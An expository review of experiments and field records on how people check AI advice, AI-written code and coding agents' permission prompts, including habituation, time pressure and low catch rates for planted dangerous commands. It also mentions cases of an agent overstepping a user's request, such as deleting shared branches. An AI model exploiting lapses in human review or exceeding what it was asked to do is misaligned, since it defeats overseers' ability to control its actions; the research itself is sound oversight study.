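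In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether both showed the same person. With the faces no longer visible, they saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer without a time limit.

Participants changed their verdict on 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. Hua and colleagues describe the higher rate after two seconds as greater reliance, but they point out that people with less time made more mistakes at first and so disagreed with the system more often. The published averages imply that about 63% of first answers were right after two seconds and 68% after ten. By a rough calculation, participants changed their minds in a little under half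 of their disagreements with the system in both conditions. The shorter look may have led to more mistakes for the system to correct without making people more likely to defer when they disagreed with it.

When the system was wrong, people were less accurate with its help than without it, by 44% in relative terms after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look. Viewing time had no statistically significant effect on this loss, but each person saw only two system errors per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. An earlier experiment by the same researchers also found no significant effects, possibly because its faces were too easy to match.

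Participants' confidence in their first answer mattered much more. Those who had guessed switched to the system's verdict on 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had felt certain switched on 6.7% of trials in either case. These percentages are of all trials, including those on which participants already agreed with the system. Participants showed little sign of being able to tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones, which may be because the faces were no longer on the screen.

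Evidence accumulation theory can explain why the same advice might do more harm under a deadline. For the master's thesis *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human expert. Van Rossum found that advice mainly started people closer to the threshold for choosing the recommended answer.

Suppose 60% of the pieces of evidence point to the right answer, and a person decides once one answer is ahead by θ pieces. Wrong advice gives the wrong answer a head start of h pieces. The chance that she chooses the wrong answer is then

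(1.5^(θ+h) − 1) / (1.5^(2θ) − 1),

where 1.5 is 60/40. Without advice h is 0, and with correct advice it is negative. The table gives her chance of being right if advice is worth two pieces of evidence and a deadline lowers θ from 10 to 5.

| Lead required | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pieces | 98.3% | 99.3% | 96.1% |
| 5 pieces | 88.4% | 95.8% | 71.6% |

Wrong advice lowers the reviewer's accuracy by about 2 percentage points when she is careful and 17 when she is hurried, although she gives the advice the same head start in both cases. Correct advice also helps her more when she is hurried. With a head start of five pieces of evidence, she would do better with the AI than without it as long as it was right more than about 69% of the time.

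In van Rossum's experiment, however, people's initial leaning toward advice depended on its source and accuracy. With enough time, they leaned against AI advice that was right only 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced this distrust but did not make them rely more on AI advice that was right 80% of the time. Time pressure made them follow a human adviser more only if the advice was good.

### Pressure to be right

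People can also be under pressure because the stakes are high. Unlike time pressure, this performance pressure gives them a reason to slow down. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested both kinds of pressure on the same people. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people are right only about 55% of the time. They answered, saw the AI's verdict, and answered again. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews.

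Every participant worked under three payment schemes. In the ordinary condition, each correct answer earned 50 cents. In the high-stakes condition, the researchers also deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. In the time-pressure condition, they paid the 50 cents only if the correct answer came within 30 seconds.

When participants could lose money, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. An earlier version of the paper reported that higher stakes improved people's use of advice. In the later version, the effect depends on the explanation that came with the verdict. When the explanation was highlighted words, participants facing a loss made better use of correct advice and resisted wrong advice about equally well. When ChatGPT wrote the explanation, they made worse use of correct advice and were worse at resisting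 wrong advice.

The 30-second limit lowered accuracy slightly, and the type of pressure had a significant effect on accuracy in the researchers' regression. With the limit, participants took 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 without it, so many rushed more than they needed to. One wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

In both groups that received explanations, hurried participants resisted less of the wrong advice and used less of the correct advice. Greater trust in the AI can't fully explain this, because more trusting participants would have used more of the correct advice. Hurried participants seem to have become less able to tell good advice from bad (less sensitive, in signal detection terms), not just more willing to accept advice. The evidence is weak, though, because the regressions found no significant effect of time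 pressure on either measure of reliance.

Money had a clearer benefit in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). With money at stake, participants declined to answer more often, with or without AI advice. They also gave more correct answers, but only when they had advice. The incentives did not remove the main effect of the advice, which was to make people less willing to admit they didn't know. A trial registered in August 2026, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, is designed to study both time limits and financial incentives but has not reported results.

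The stakes in a fictional scenario differ from a personal cost to the participant. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 military cadets and officers play drone operators who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of those with a moral conflict, such as a threat to allied troops that could be removed only by endangering civilians. The researchers report no effect of the time limit or the AI on these rates.

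Participants did feel less responsible when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds. Ratings were also lower with the AI than without it. Salatino and colleagues interpret the effect of the time limit as support for the idea that pressure leads to overreliance. But they do not report how often participants followed wrong recommendations, and people can feel slightly less responsible without changing their decisions.

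### Why the results differ

The table compares the designs.

| Experiment | Participants | Limit | Quality of advice | Measure | Result under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 316 people online | Recommended 60 seconds per puzzle | 60% best, 20% inferior, 20% wrong | Poor advice accepted when shown with the puzzle | Rose from 41% to 59% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff | 10-second countdown | Very accurate on about half the images | Correct judgments overturned | About 7% with and without the limit |
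| Hua and colleagues | 129 people online | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look | 92.3% correct | Loss of accuracy when the system was wrong | No significant difference |
| van Rossum | 74 people | Sufficient time or time pressure | 60% or 80% correct | Tendency to agree with the AI | Less distrust of poor advice |
| Haduong and Smith | 302 people online | 30 seconds to earn a bonus | 50% correct | Accuracy after advice | Slightly lower |
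| Salatino and colleagues | 36 cadets and officers | 15 or 4 seconds | Not reported | Share of attacks | No reported effect |

Acceptance of bad advice increased most clearly in the experiment where people saw the recommendation before forming an answer and the AI was often wrong. These conditions make overreliance more likely and easier to detect. Hua and colleagues had only two system errors per condition, so they were much less likely to find an increase. Rosbach and colleagues counted only changes that crossed a single threshold, so the number of overturned judgments could stay the same even if the pathologists moved closer to the AI.

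How much people gain from following the advice also depends on how well they do without it. In the face experiment, people were right about 65% of the time on their own, so they gained a lot from a system that was right 92% of the time. With its advice they were still right only 79% of the time, because they rejected some of its correct verdicts. By contrast, people who already do a task well have little to gain from a mediocre aid. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* failed to replicate an earlier finding that time pressure improved performance when people had an automated aid. Hurried participants searched X-ray images of luggage faster but detected less, and the moderately reliable aid helped little.

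Older research on automation is also inconsistent. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about unmanned vehicles, and detected fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, but Salatino and colleagues cite the same experiment for the many wrong recommendations its participants accepted. Both descriptions can be true, because people can accept many wrong recommendations under a deadline without accepting more than they would with extra time.

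A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for a heavy workload. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many specimens, not because each one has a ten-second limit. Like the 15-second limit on the gambles, the countdown kept participants from using time saved on easy cases for doubtful ones, so it may have made difficult images harder than they would be at work. But it lasted for only ten images in a row, too few to show how several hours of work affect an expert's judgment.

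Finally, the results come from people using particular systems. Swaroop et al. and Hua et al. simulated their AI, and the pathologists used an image detector trained on a single set of breast cancer images. Only Haduong and Smith included text from a language model, and they had ChatGPT justify whatever verdict a separate, simpler classifier had given. A current model that reaches its own answer and supports it with checkable evidence might mislead people less often, but people might also find it harder to doubt when it is wrong, especially when they have little time to decide.

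## Experiments in which people check AI work and approve AI actions

In the experiments on AI advice, people had to answer a question and an AI suggested an answer. Raters, code reviewers and people who answer permission prompts judge something the AI has already written or wants to do, so experiments on these jobs are closer to the insurance reviewer's work. But most of these experiments let people work at their own pace, so they are better evidence of which cues people use than of how a deadline affects their reviewing.

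### Appearance as a cue to quality

Compar:IA is a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous language models, see the answers side by side, and vote for the better one. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes to find which features of an answer were associated with winning.

A strong model might happen to use a lot of bold text but win for other reasons. To allow for this, the researchers gave each language model a strength, β, and each feature a weight, γ:

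log odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

Each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. If the weight for bold text is 0.104, having one standard deviation more bold text multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.104, or 1.11. If the two answers would otherwise split the vote equally, the one with more bold text gets 52.6% and the other gets 47.4%.

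The table gives the increase in the odds of winning for a lead of one standard deviation.

| Feature | Considered alone | With the other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Most of the figures shrink from left to right because these features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more headings, lists and bold text than a short one, so when researchers consider one feature alone, its figure includes some of the effect of the others. When they accounted for everything else, greater length raised the odds by 8.3%.

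*compar:IA* (2026), a description of the website and its data, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting. But users have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, and more varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. This was one of the most consistent associations. Bold text, which users can see at a glance, had a much weaker association with winning in conversations where the user had asked a follow-up question before voting. Those users may have read more closely, or they may have had different kinds of questions.

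Zilinskas and colleagues measured how far voters' choices followed a cue, but not the cue's validity. They point out that a longer answer may win because it is more complete. When they removed the effects of all the features from the website's ranking of models, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. However, comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability better. Voting for the longer answer may therefore be a reasonable shortcut on this website. It would stop being reasonable if companies trained models on such votes and the models learned to write longer answers that were no more correct.

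Evidence about confident wording is weaker. *compar:IA* mentions it as a likely influence, but Zilinskas and colleagues did not include it among their features. It may not help raters much, because they can't use it to choose between two answers that both sound confident.

People may be less attracted to length than AI judges are. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which collected human preferences between long answers, examined 419 cases in which GPT-4o, an older language model, disagreed with people. The model preferred the longer answer in 248 cases, and people preferred it in the other 171. People may still have favoured longer answers to some degree.

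Users of Compar:IA vote without a deadline, and Zilinskas and colleagues did not compare hurried votes with unhurried ones, so their study cannot show whether time pressure makes bold text influence votes more. It might, since bold text is one of the few things a person can take in within seconds.

### Quick comparisons and slow checklists

A quicker method of judging can also be more accurate. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys evaluate AI-written legal work, such as a client email or a list of questions for jurors. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions for each of 30 tasks, using prompts intended to produce three levels of quality. The attorneys scored versions against a detailed list of criteria, and they also chose the better version from pairs.

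Comparing took less than half as long as scoring and put the version meant to be better ahead 66.9% of the time. Scoring did so only 54.2% of the time, not much better than chance. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research that may explain the difference. A rater's overall impression can influence their scores on individual criteria, and a list of criteria can leave out qualities that experienced people recognise but find hard to put into words.

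Comparison looks even better when the judgments are combined. The researchers collected 1,530 comparisons over 30 tasks, or about 17 for each pair of versions if they divided them evenly. If each judgment is independent and right 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. But a reviewer at work usually decides alone, so she would choose the worse version about one time in three.

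Comparison also requires two versions, and the insurance reviewer has only one letter. Even if she had two, the better one might not be good enough to send, because both could misstate the same policy clause. The result is therefore more useful to a company that collects ratings for training than to someone who approves finished work. The experiment also treated the order of quality that the researchers had tried to produce with their prompts as the correct one. If the better versions also looked more polished, the attorneys could have recognised some of them by appearance.

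### Defects that pass the tests

In the controlled study in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who could program in Python each worked on six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote a function directly into a file, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it with examples or ask the agent questions. Participants had to run and pass a set of automatic checks before submitting the work. They couldn't see the checks, but were told in the instructions that a pass covered only basic functionality.

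The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and in the last two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. In one of the last two, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. A charge of $50 followed by a refund of $50 should leave a total of zero, but the code gave $50. Testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed the mistake, because the code handled cancellations correctly.

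The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 65 of them, participants did more than run the automatic checks. In 40 tasks they examined a risk relevant to the requirements, in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. They repaired 28 defects, two of them without a targeted test. The table divides the 71 tasks by how far the review got.

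| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Further checks were too general to reveal the defect | 23 |
| The participant examined a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The evidence was there, but the participant did not recognise the defect | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| The participant repaired the defect after a targeted test | 26 |
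| The participant repaired the defect in another way | 2 |

Reviewers missed 43 defects, but only six of those misses came from the simplest shortcut, accepting the code only because it had passed the automatic checks. Far more came from checks that took some effort but could not have exposed the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work when it might still misunderstand the requirement.

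In the 40 tasks where participants chose a relevant risk, they produced evidence of the defect in 35 and recognised the defect in 30. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as the same class tag, checked, and found that it did not. Another "assumed the solution was correct" after the automatic checks and some test cases had passed. Both had run tests, so a manager who counted tests would have rated them as equally careful.

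Some defects were much easier to find than others. Nine of the 12 participants given the refund task repaired its defect, but only one of 12 repaired the defect in a task where the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Most people probably think to test refunds in a billing function, while fewer think to test back-to-back times. The overall catch rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

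The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Participants were no more likely to check further in the last three, but they recognised the defect more often. They had seen the results for their first three solutions by then, and one said that failing a task after feeling good about it suggested there "might be a trap". Practice may also have helped. Reviewers at work have less reason to be suspicious, because they seldom find out so quickly what they have missed, and an agent seldom starts with faulty code in four tasks out of six.

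Participants with more skill in Python also repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable association with success. Delegating work apparently doesn't teach people how to check it, which is a problem for developers like the one who accepted code in Go, a language he barely knew.

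### Confidence and time

After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had repaired the defect. In the first half, for instance, their average rating was 4.30 after a repair and 4.12 after a miss. An employer who sent only low-confidence cases to a second reviewer would therefore have overlooked most of the misses.

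Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones, so a rating is more informative when compared with the same person's other ratings than with other people's.

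Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But participants chose how long to spend, and those who found a defect then had to repair it and test the result, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught many of the missed defects. If everyone checked for 5.8 minutes and those who found a defect spent another five repairing it, the averages would be the same as in the experiment, even though no one had checked for longer.

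Repair probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When participants caught a defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 42.5% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, although they could have spent some of the pauses waiting for the agent to finish a repair. But more time is of little use to reviewers who don't think of the right thing to test, and the tasks that took longest did not have the highest catch rates. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the refund task and 8.7 minutes on the one with adjoining classes, where they did much worse.

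The researchers also looked at whether an obvious failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people check more closely, but only briefly, and warn that the second group had only six people.

Another result also casts doubt on this explanation. When the silent defect came before the obvious failure in a set of three tasks, participants repaired about 39% of the silent defects. If extra caution had simply worn off, the repair rate should have returned to about that level instead of falling to 9%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. However, the six people may have been unusually weak reviewers, or they may have been less careful because the silent defect always came last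 in their set.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. They worked in an environment set up for the study and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

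Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. The block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The experiment had more than a thousand testers, so a repeat with similar testers would probably give an overall rate between 11% and 16%.

It is less clear how well the figure applies to developers at work. The testers weren't using their own files or working on real projects, so a command that deleted everything might not have worried them. A developer with a month of unsaved work on the same computer has much more reason to read the prompt. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know that the researchers were interested in the prompts. They may have put their effort into the coding because they thought that was what mattered.

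The dangerous commands may also have been easier to recognise than many real ones. Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous, and because only the text of the prompt changed, a command could be unrelated to the agent's task. An agent that makes a real mistake is more likely to propose a command that fits the task, such as deleting a folder of old files that still contains something important. The choice of commands may therefore have made the catch rate too high, although the unreal setting may have made it too low.

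Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures when it announced that an automatic check would replace most permission prompts by default, and a low human catch rate supports that decision. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recalls Cat Wu of Anthropic saying at a conference, before the figures came out, that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". She may already have seen the results. An outside firm recorded the testers' decisions, but independent researchers would need the list of commands and the individual responses to check the company's conclusion.

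### False alarms and long sessions

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that false alarm rate, readers cannot know how well the testers could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, or how this changed over a session.

Suppose that early in a session testers refuse 17% of dangerous commands and 4% of harmless ones. If they later refuse 5% of dangerous commands and 0.7% of harmless ones, then according to the standard version of signal detection theory they are still equally good at telling the two apart and have only become less willing to refuse anything. If they instead refuse 5% of dangerous commands and still refuse 4% of harmless ones, they can hardly tell the difference. Reminding testers of the harm a mistake could do might help in the first case, but in the second they would need commands that are easier to understand, or a rest.

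The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but it could also reflect differences between the testers who saw the dangerous command early and those who saw it late. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position, which would have made such differences unlikely.

If it wasn't, the two groups could differ for reasons other than repetition. Suppose careful testers block 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones block 2%, however many prompts they have already answered. If hasty testers get through more prompts, they will make up a larger share of the people who see the command late. With 65% careful testers in the early group and 13% in the late group, the catch rates would be about 17% and 5%, even though no individual had become less careful.

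Even with a random position, other things would change along with the number of prompts. Someone who has answered 50 prompts has also worked longer and may be tired, keen to finish, or reassured by 50 requests that caused no trouble. To separate these explanations, researchers could have one group answer 50 prompts in an hour and another answer ten in the same time, then give both the same dangerous command. If the first group blocked it less often, tiredness from the length of the session could not be the reason, though the more frequent interruptions might be.

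Anthropic nevertheless measured the misses directly, which Salerno and colleagues could not do with a survey. The catch rate for commands described as clearly dangerous was 13.6%. Even if working developers caught three times as many as people did in this artificial setting, they would still approve 59 of every 100.

### The work that checking adds

In these experiments on code and commands, time and workload differed because people worked at different speeds or a session had gone on for longer. Nobody gave reviewers a short deadline for some of the faulty work and a long one for the rest. Testing the effect of deadlines this way would take a larger experiment than the one in *Looks Fine to Me*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 39% to 25%, researchers would need about 170 faulty tasks with each deadline, even if every task had a different reviewer.

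Some researchers have deliberately varied the load by changing the kind of AI help people get. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang (2026) gave 60 people three Python programming tasks. Participants had suggestions inside the code, a chat window, a more structured way of prompting, or no AI. All the AI versions used the same language model, so differences between them came from how people worked with it, not from the model's quality.

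According to CHI 2026 map, a website that reviews papers from that year's CHI conference on human–computer interaction, one study found that AI help reduced workload, saved time and made programs more correct, but people also had to check and repair the AI's code. The researchers combined five signs of this work into an index of verification load: failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities. The index varied with the type of AI help and the complexity of the task. It also accounted for part of the increase in stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

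This suggests that checking can tire people even when AI makes the job as a whole easier. A reviewer might get through her first ten items faster with AI and then be too tired to examine the eleventh properly. However, Fan and colleagues controlled the type of help and the tasks but not the verification load. Someone who is already tired may make more mistakes, rewrite more code and pause more often, so fatigue could raise the index as well as result from checking. The experiment was also mostly a single session, with a small check the next day, so it can't establish what happens after months of this work.

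It is also unclear what the pauses mean. In the index they count as a sign of load, but in *Looks Fine to Me* participants who caught a defect spent more of their time not typing. Pauses could be a sign of both load and careful reading, which takes effort but helps people find defects. A manager who tried to reduce verification load by shortening the pauses might also reduce the catch rate.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found, by contrast, that AI help increased the workload of people trying to understand existing code, regardless of the code's size or their level of experience. The researchers explain that participants still had to understand the code and now also had to compare it with what the AI told them. People with better knowledge of Java, the programming language used, read the code more efficiently without AI, but AI help increased their effort about as much as everyone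 else's.

The two experiments probably had conflicting results because the tasks were different. Programmers who ask AI for new code don't have to write it themselves, which may save more effort than checking it adds. Someone who has to understand existing code still has to read it, so an AI explanation adds to the reading.

Reviewing is closer to the second kind of task. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to read a set of changes, and an AI summary takes her two minutes to read and another four to compare with the code. Doing all of this takes 26 minutes. The summary saves time only if it lets her skip more than six minutes of reading, for example by directing her to the three files that matter. If she reads only the summary, she saves 18 minutes but relies on the AI to report its own mistakes.

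## Records of review in working organisations

Unlike studies in which researchers plant faults, records of real reviews seldom include the right answer for each item. But they cover many thousands of decisions by people with their own queues to clear and their own work at stake.

### Seven months of agent pull requests

*Habituation at the Gate* uses records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review each other's changes. It examines pull requests that coding agents submitted to fairly popular projects, mostly between January and July 2025. The study covers the 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total. A reviewer can approve the changes, request further changes, or just comment. The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten groups in chronological order.

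| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points between the two extremes, but only from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second half of each person's reviews. Between the same halves, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

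Of the 400 reviewers, 52% approved a larger share in the second half of their reviews, 28% approved a smaller share, and 20% stayed the same. But a typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, about eight in each half. Even if nobody had changed, chance would have made roughly 40% of such reviewers look more approving and 40% less approving. The 28% may therefore include few people who really became stricter.

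### Three explanations for rising approval

One explanation for the rise in approval rates is that the agents' code was good, or got better, and reviewers learned to trust it. Another is that reviewers approved work to clear a backlog. The third is habituation, which the researchers think fits best because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many as before.

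However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully someone reads. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, so comments per review should fall as approvals rise, even if people read as carefully as ever. If approvals always average 0.4 comments, the other reviews must have averaged about 1.25 in the first tenth to give the overall average of 1.01. If neither average changed, the shift toward approvals would lower the overall average to 0.89, accounting for just over half of the actual fall. If approvals had no comments, the shift would lower it to 0.81, accounting for nearly all of the fall.

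The delay includes the time a pull request spends waiting, so one that waits 13 hours may then get a one-minute review. The longer delay seems to reflect a backlog, but reviewers may also have left agents' work until later because it no longer worried them, which would fit earned trust. The researchers had no record of how many other items each person had waiting, and they found no clear relationship between delay and approval.

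One test of earned trust compared reviews of agents' pull requests with reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for agents' pull requests was about ten percentage points higher than for people's. This shift makes it unlikely that reviewers had simply become more lenient about everything, but it could also have happened because the agents improved. The typical size of agents' pull requests didn't change, which rules out smaller changes as the explanation but not better ones.

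The researchers also fitted a model for each reviewer that predicted approval from the date and the number of earlier reviews. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for only 46%. If the agents had improved steadily during the year, the date should have mattered more. But each reviewer's experience increased as the year went on, and few people had enough reviews to separate the two effects. Experience could also have improved the code, since some reviewers may have given the agent its task and learned to write better instructions.

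The records don't include a measure of code quality. If 30% of the agents' early pull requests and 45% of their later ones were fit to approve, reviewers with unchanged standards would correctly approve about 15 percentage points more. If the share had stayed at 30%, at least 12 of every 42 late approvals would be mistakes. The records are compatible with either case, so they show that approval rose with experience but not that scrutiny became too weak. Researchers could look for habituation by examining reviews after a holiday, because a weakened response usually recovers after a break, while justified trust in an agent should not disappear in two weeks.

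### The same number of thorough reviews

He and colleagues had better information about workload. Their records from the company with the productivity target cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. As the load per reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a person's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

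Thorough reviews fell as a share of all pull requests but rose in number. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later had 310. At the rates above, the number with a written comment rose from 39 to 65, roughly in line with the larger pool of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout but approved twice as many without comment.

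This looks more like a capacity limit than habituation, because reviewers did about as many reviews with comments as before, while the extra work was either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human. Comments are an imperfect sign of careful review, though, since a reviewer may read closely and approve without comment, or write only "nice".

Reviewers also did not seem to be more lenient with AI-written code. After the target was announced, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The company did not apply the label at random, so AI-written changes may have been harder to review in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

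He and colleagues had some evidence about what happened after approval, which *Habituation at the Gate* lacked. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although neither measure would count faults nobody noticed.

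Reverts may have stayed stable because automated review, which grew from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, caught faults that people no longer looked for, or because people chose well which changes to leave unread. But faults may also have increased without raising reverts, since developers may have less reason to undo a faulty change if AI makes it quick to write a repair. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, though He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI code.

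Human review is also limited in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for work written without AI, where contributors with little ownership waited longer. Reviewers therefore no longer seem to use a contributor's standing to decide how closely to check AI-assisted changes.

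*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. The rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. This rate can fall even when reviewers are just as attentive, because two comments on an 80-line change give half the rate of two comments on a 40-line change. But some developers say openly that they have largely stopped reading code, including Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote as writing that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

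### What a 97% approval rate can prove

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. It says that most of the commands are probably safe, but that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

Whether a 97% approval rate shows poor review depends on how many prompts users should refuse. Even if every refusal is correct, the catch rate, meaning the share of dangerous prompts that users refuse, cannot exceed the share of all prompts they refuse divided by the share they should refuse. If 10% of prompts were dangerous, users who refused 3% would catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones, and the approval rate alone would be enough to prove that review was poor. If 3% or fewer were dangerous, the catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

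Nobody has published a reliable figure for d, but it is probably well below 3%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that Anthropic tested on real cases in which its agent had tried to go beyond what an employee wanted. The company had only 52 such cases. They came from sessions in which the employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

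The company's examples also suggest that real cases can be hard to recognise. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), and the agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server as well. The user might miss the problem because someone who has just asked for a cleanup expects to see a command that deletes things.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If users at work did the same, and 5 in 1,000 prompts were dangerous, fewer than one of their 30 refusals per 1,000 prompts would be of a dangerous command. The rest would be for other reasons, such as preferring another approach. The refusal rate may therefore reveal little about safety, even when it changes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier approval rate of 93%, so the refusal rate seems to have fallen from 7% to 3%.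 Better commands, busier users, habituation or a change in who uses the product could each explain the fall.

The 97% also leaves out actions that users never see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Users who find the prompts tiresome can turn them off and are then no longer counted in the approval figures. Those who still answer prompts may be more careful than average.

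### Why users reject plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands. But the rejection rates for plans and commands would differ even if users read both with equal care, because an agent is much more likely to propose a plan that needs changing than a dangerous command. Users often reject a plan just to ask for a revision, since there may be several reasonable ways to build a feature.

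Plans are also easier to judge than permission prompts, because they are in ordinary language and arrive before the work begins, when the user is still thinking about the task. A permission prompt interrupts whatever the user has moved on to, and may contain a command the user can't understand.

Reading a plan also usually saves time. Suppose it takes three minutes, 39% of plans need changing, and each change saves half an hour of wasted work. Three minutes of reading then saves an average of 11.7 minutes of work. Now suppose reading a permission prompt takes 20 seconds, 0.5% of commands are dangerous, and a dangerous command takes an hour to put right. Reading each prompt then saves an average of 18 seconds, slightly less than the time it takes. Users who hurry through prompts but study plans could be using their time sensibly.

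Reading a prompt is worth the time if the damage is severe. If the loss is ten hours instead of one, spending 20 seconds on reading prevents an average loss of three minutes. But users seldom experience such a loss, so they have little chance to learn that reading saves time on average.

### Harm that got past review

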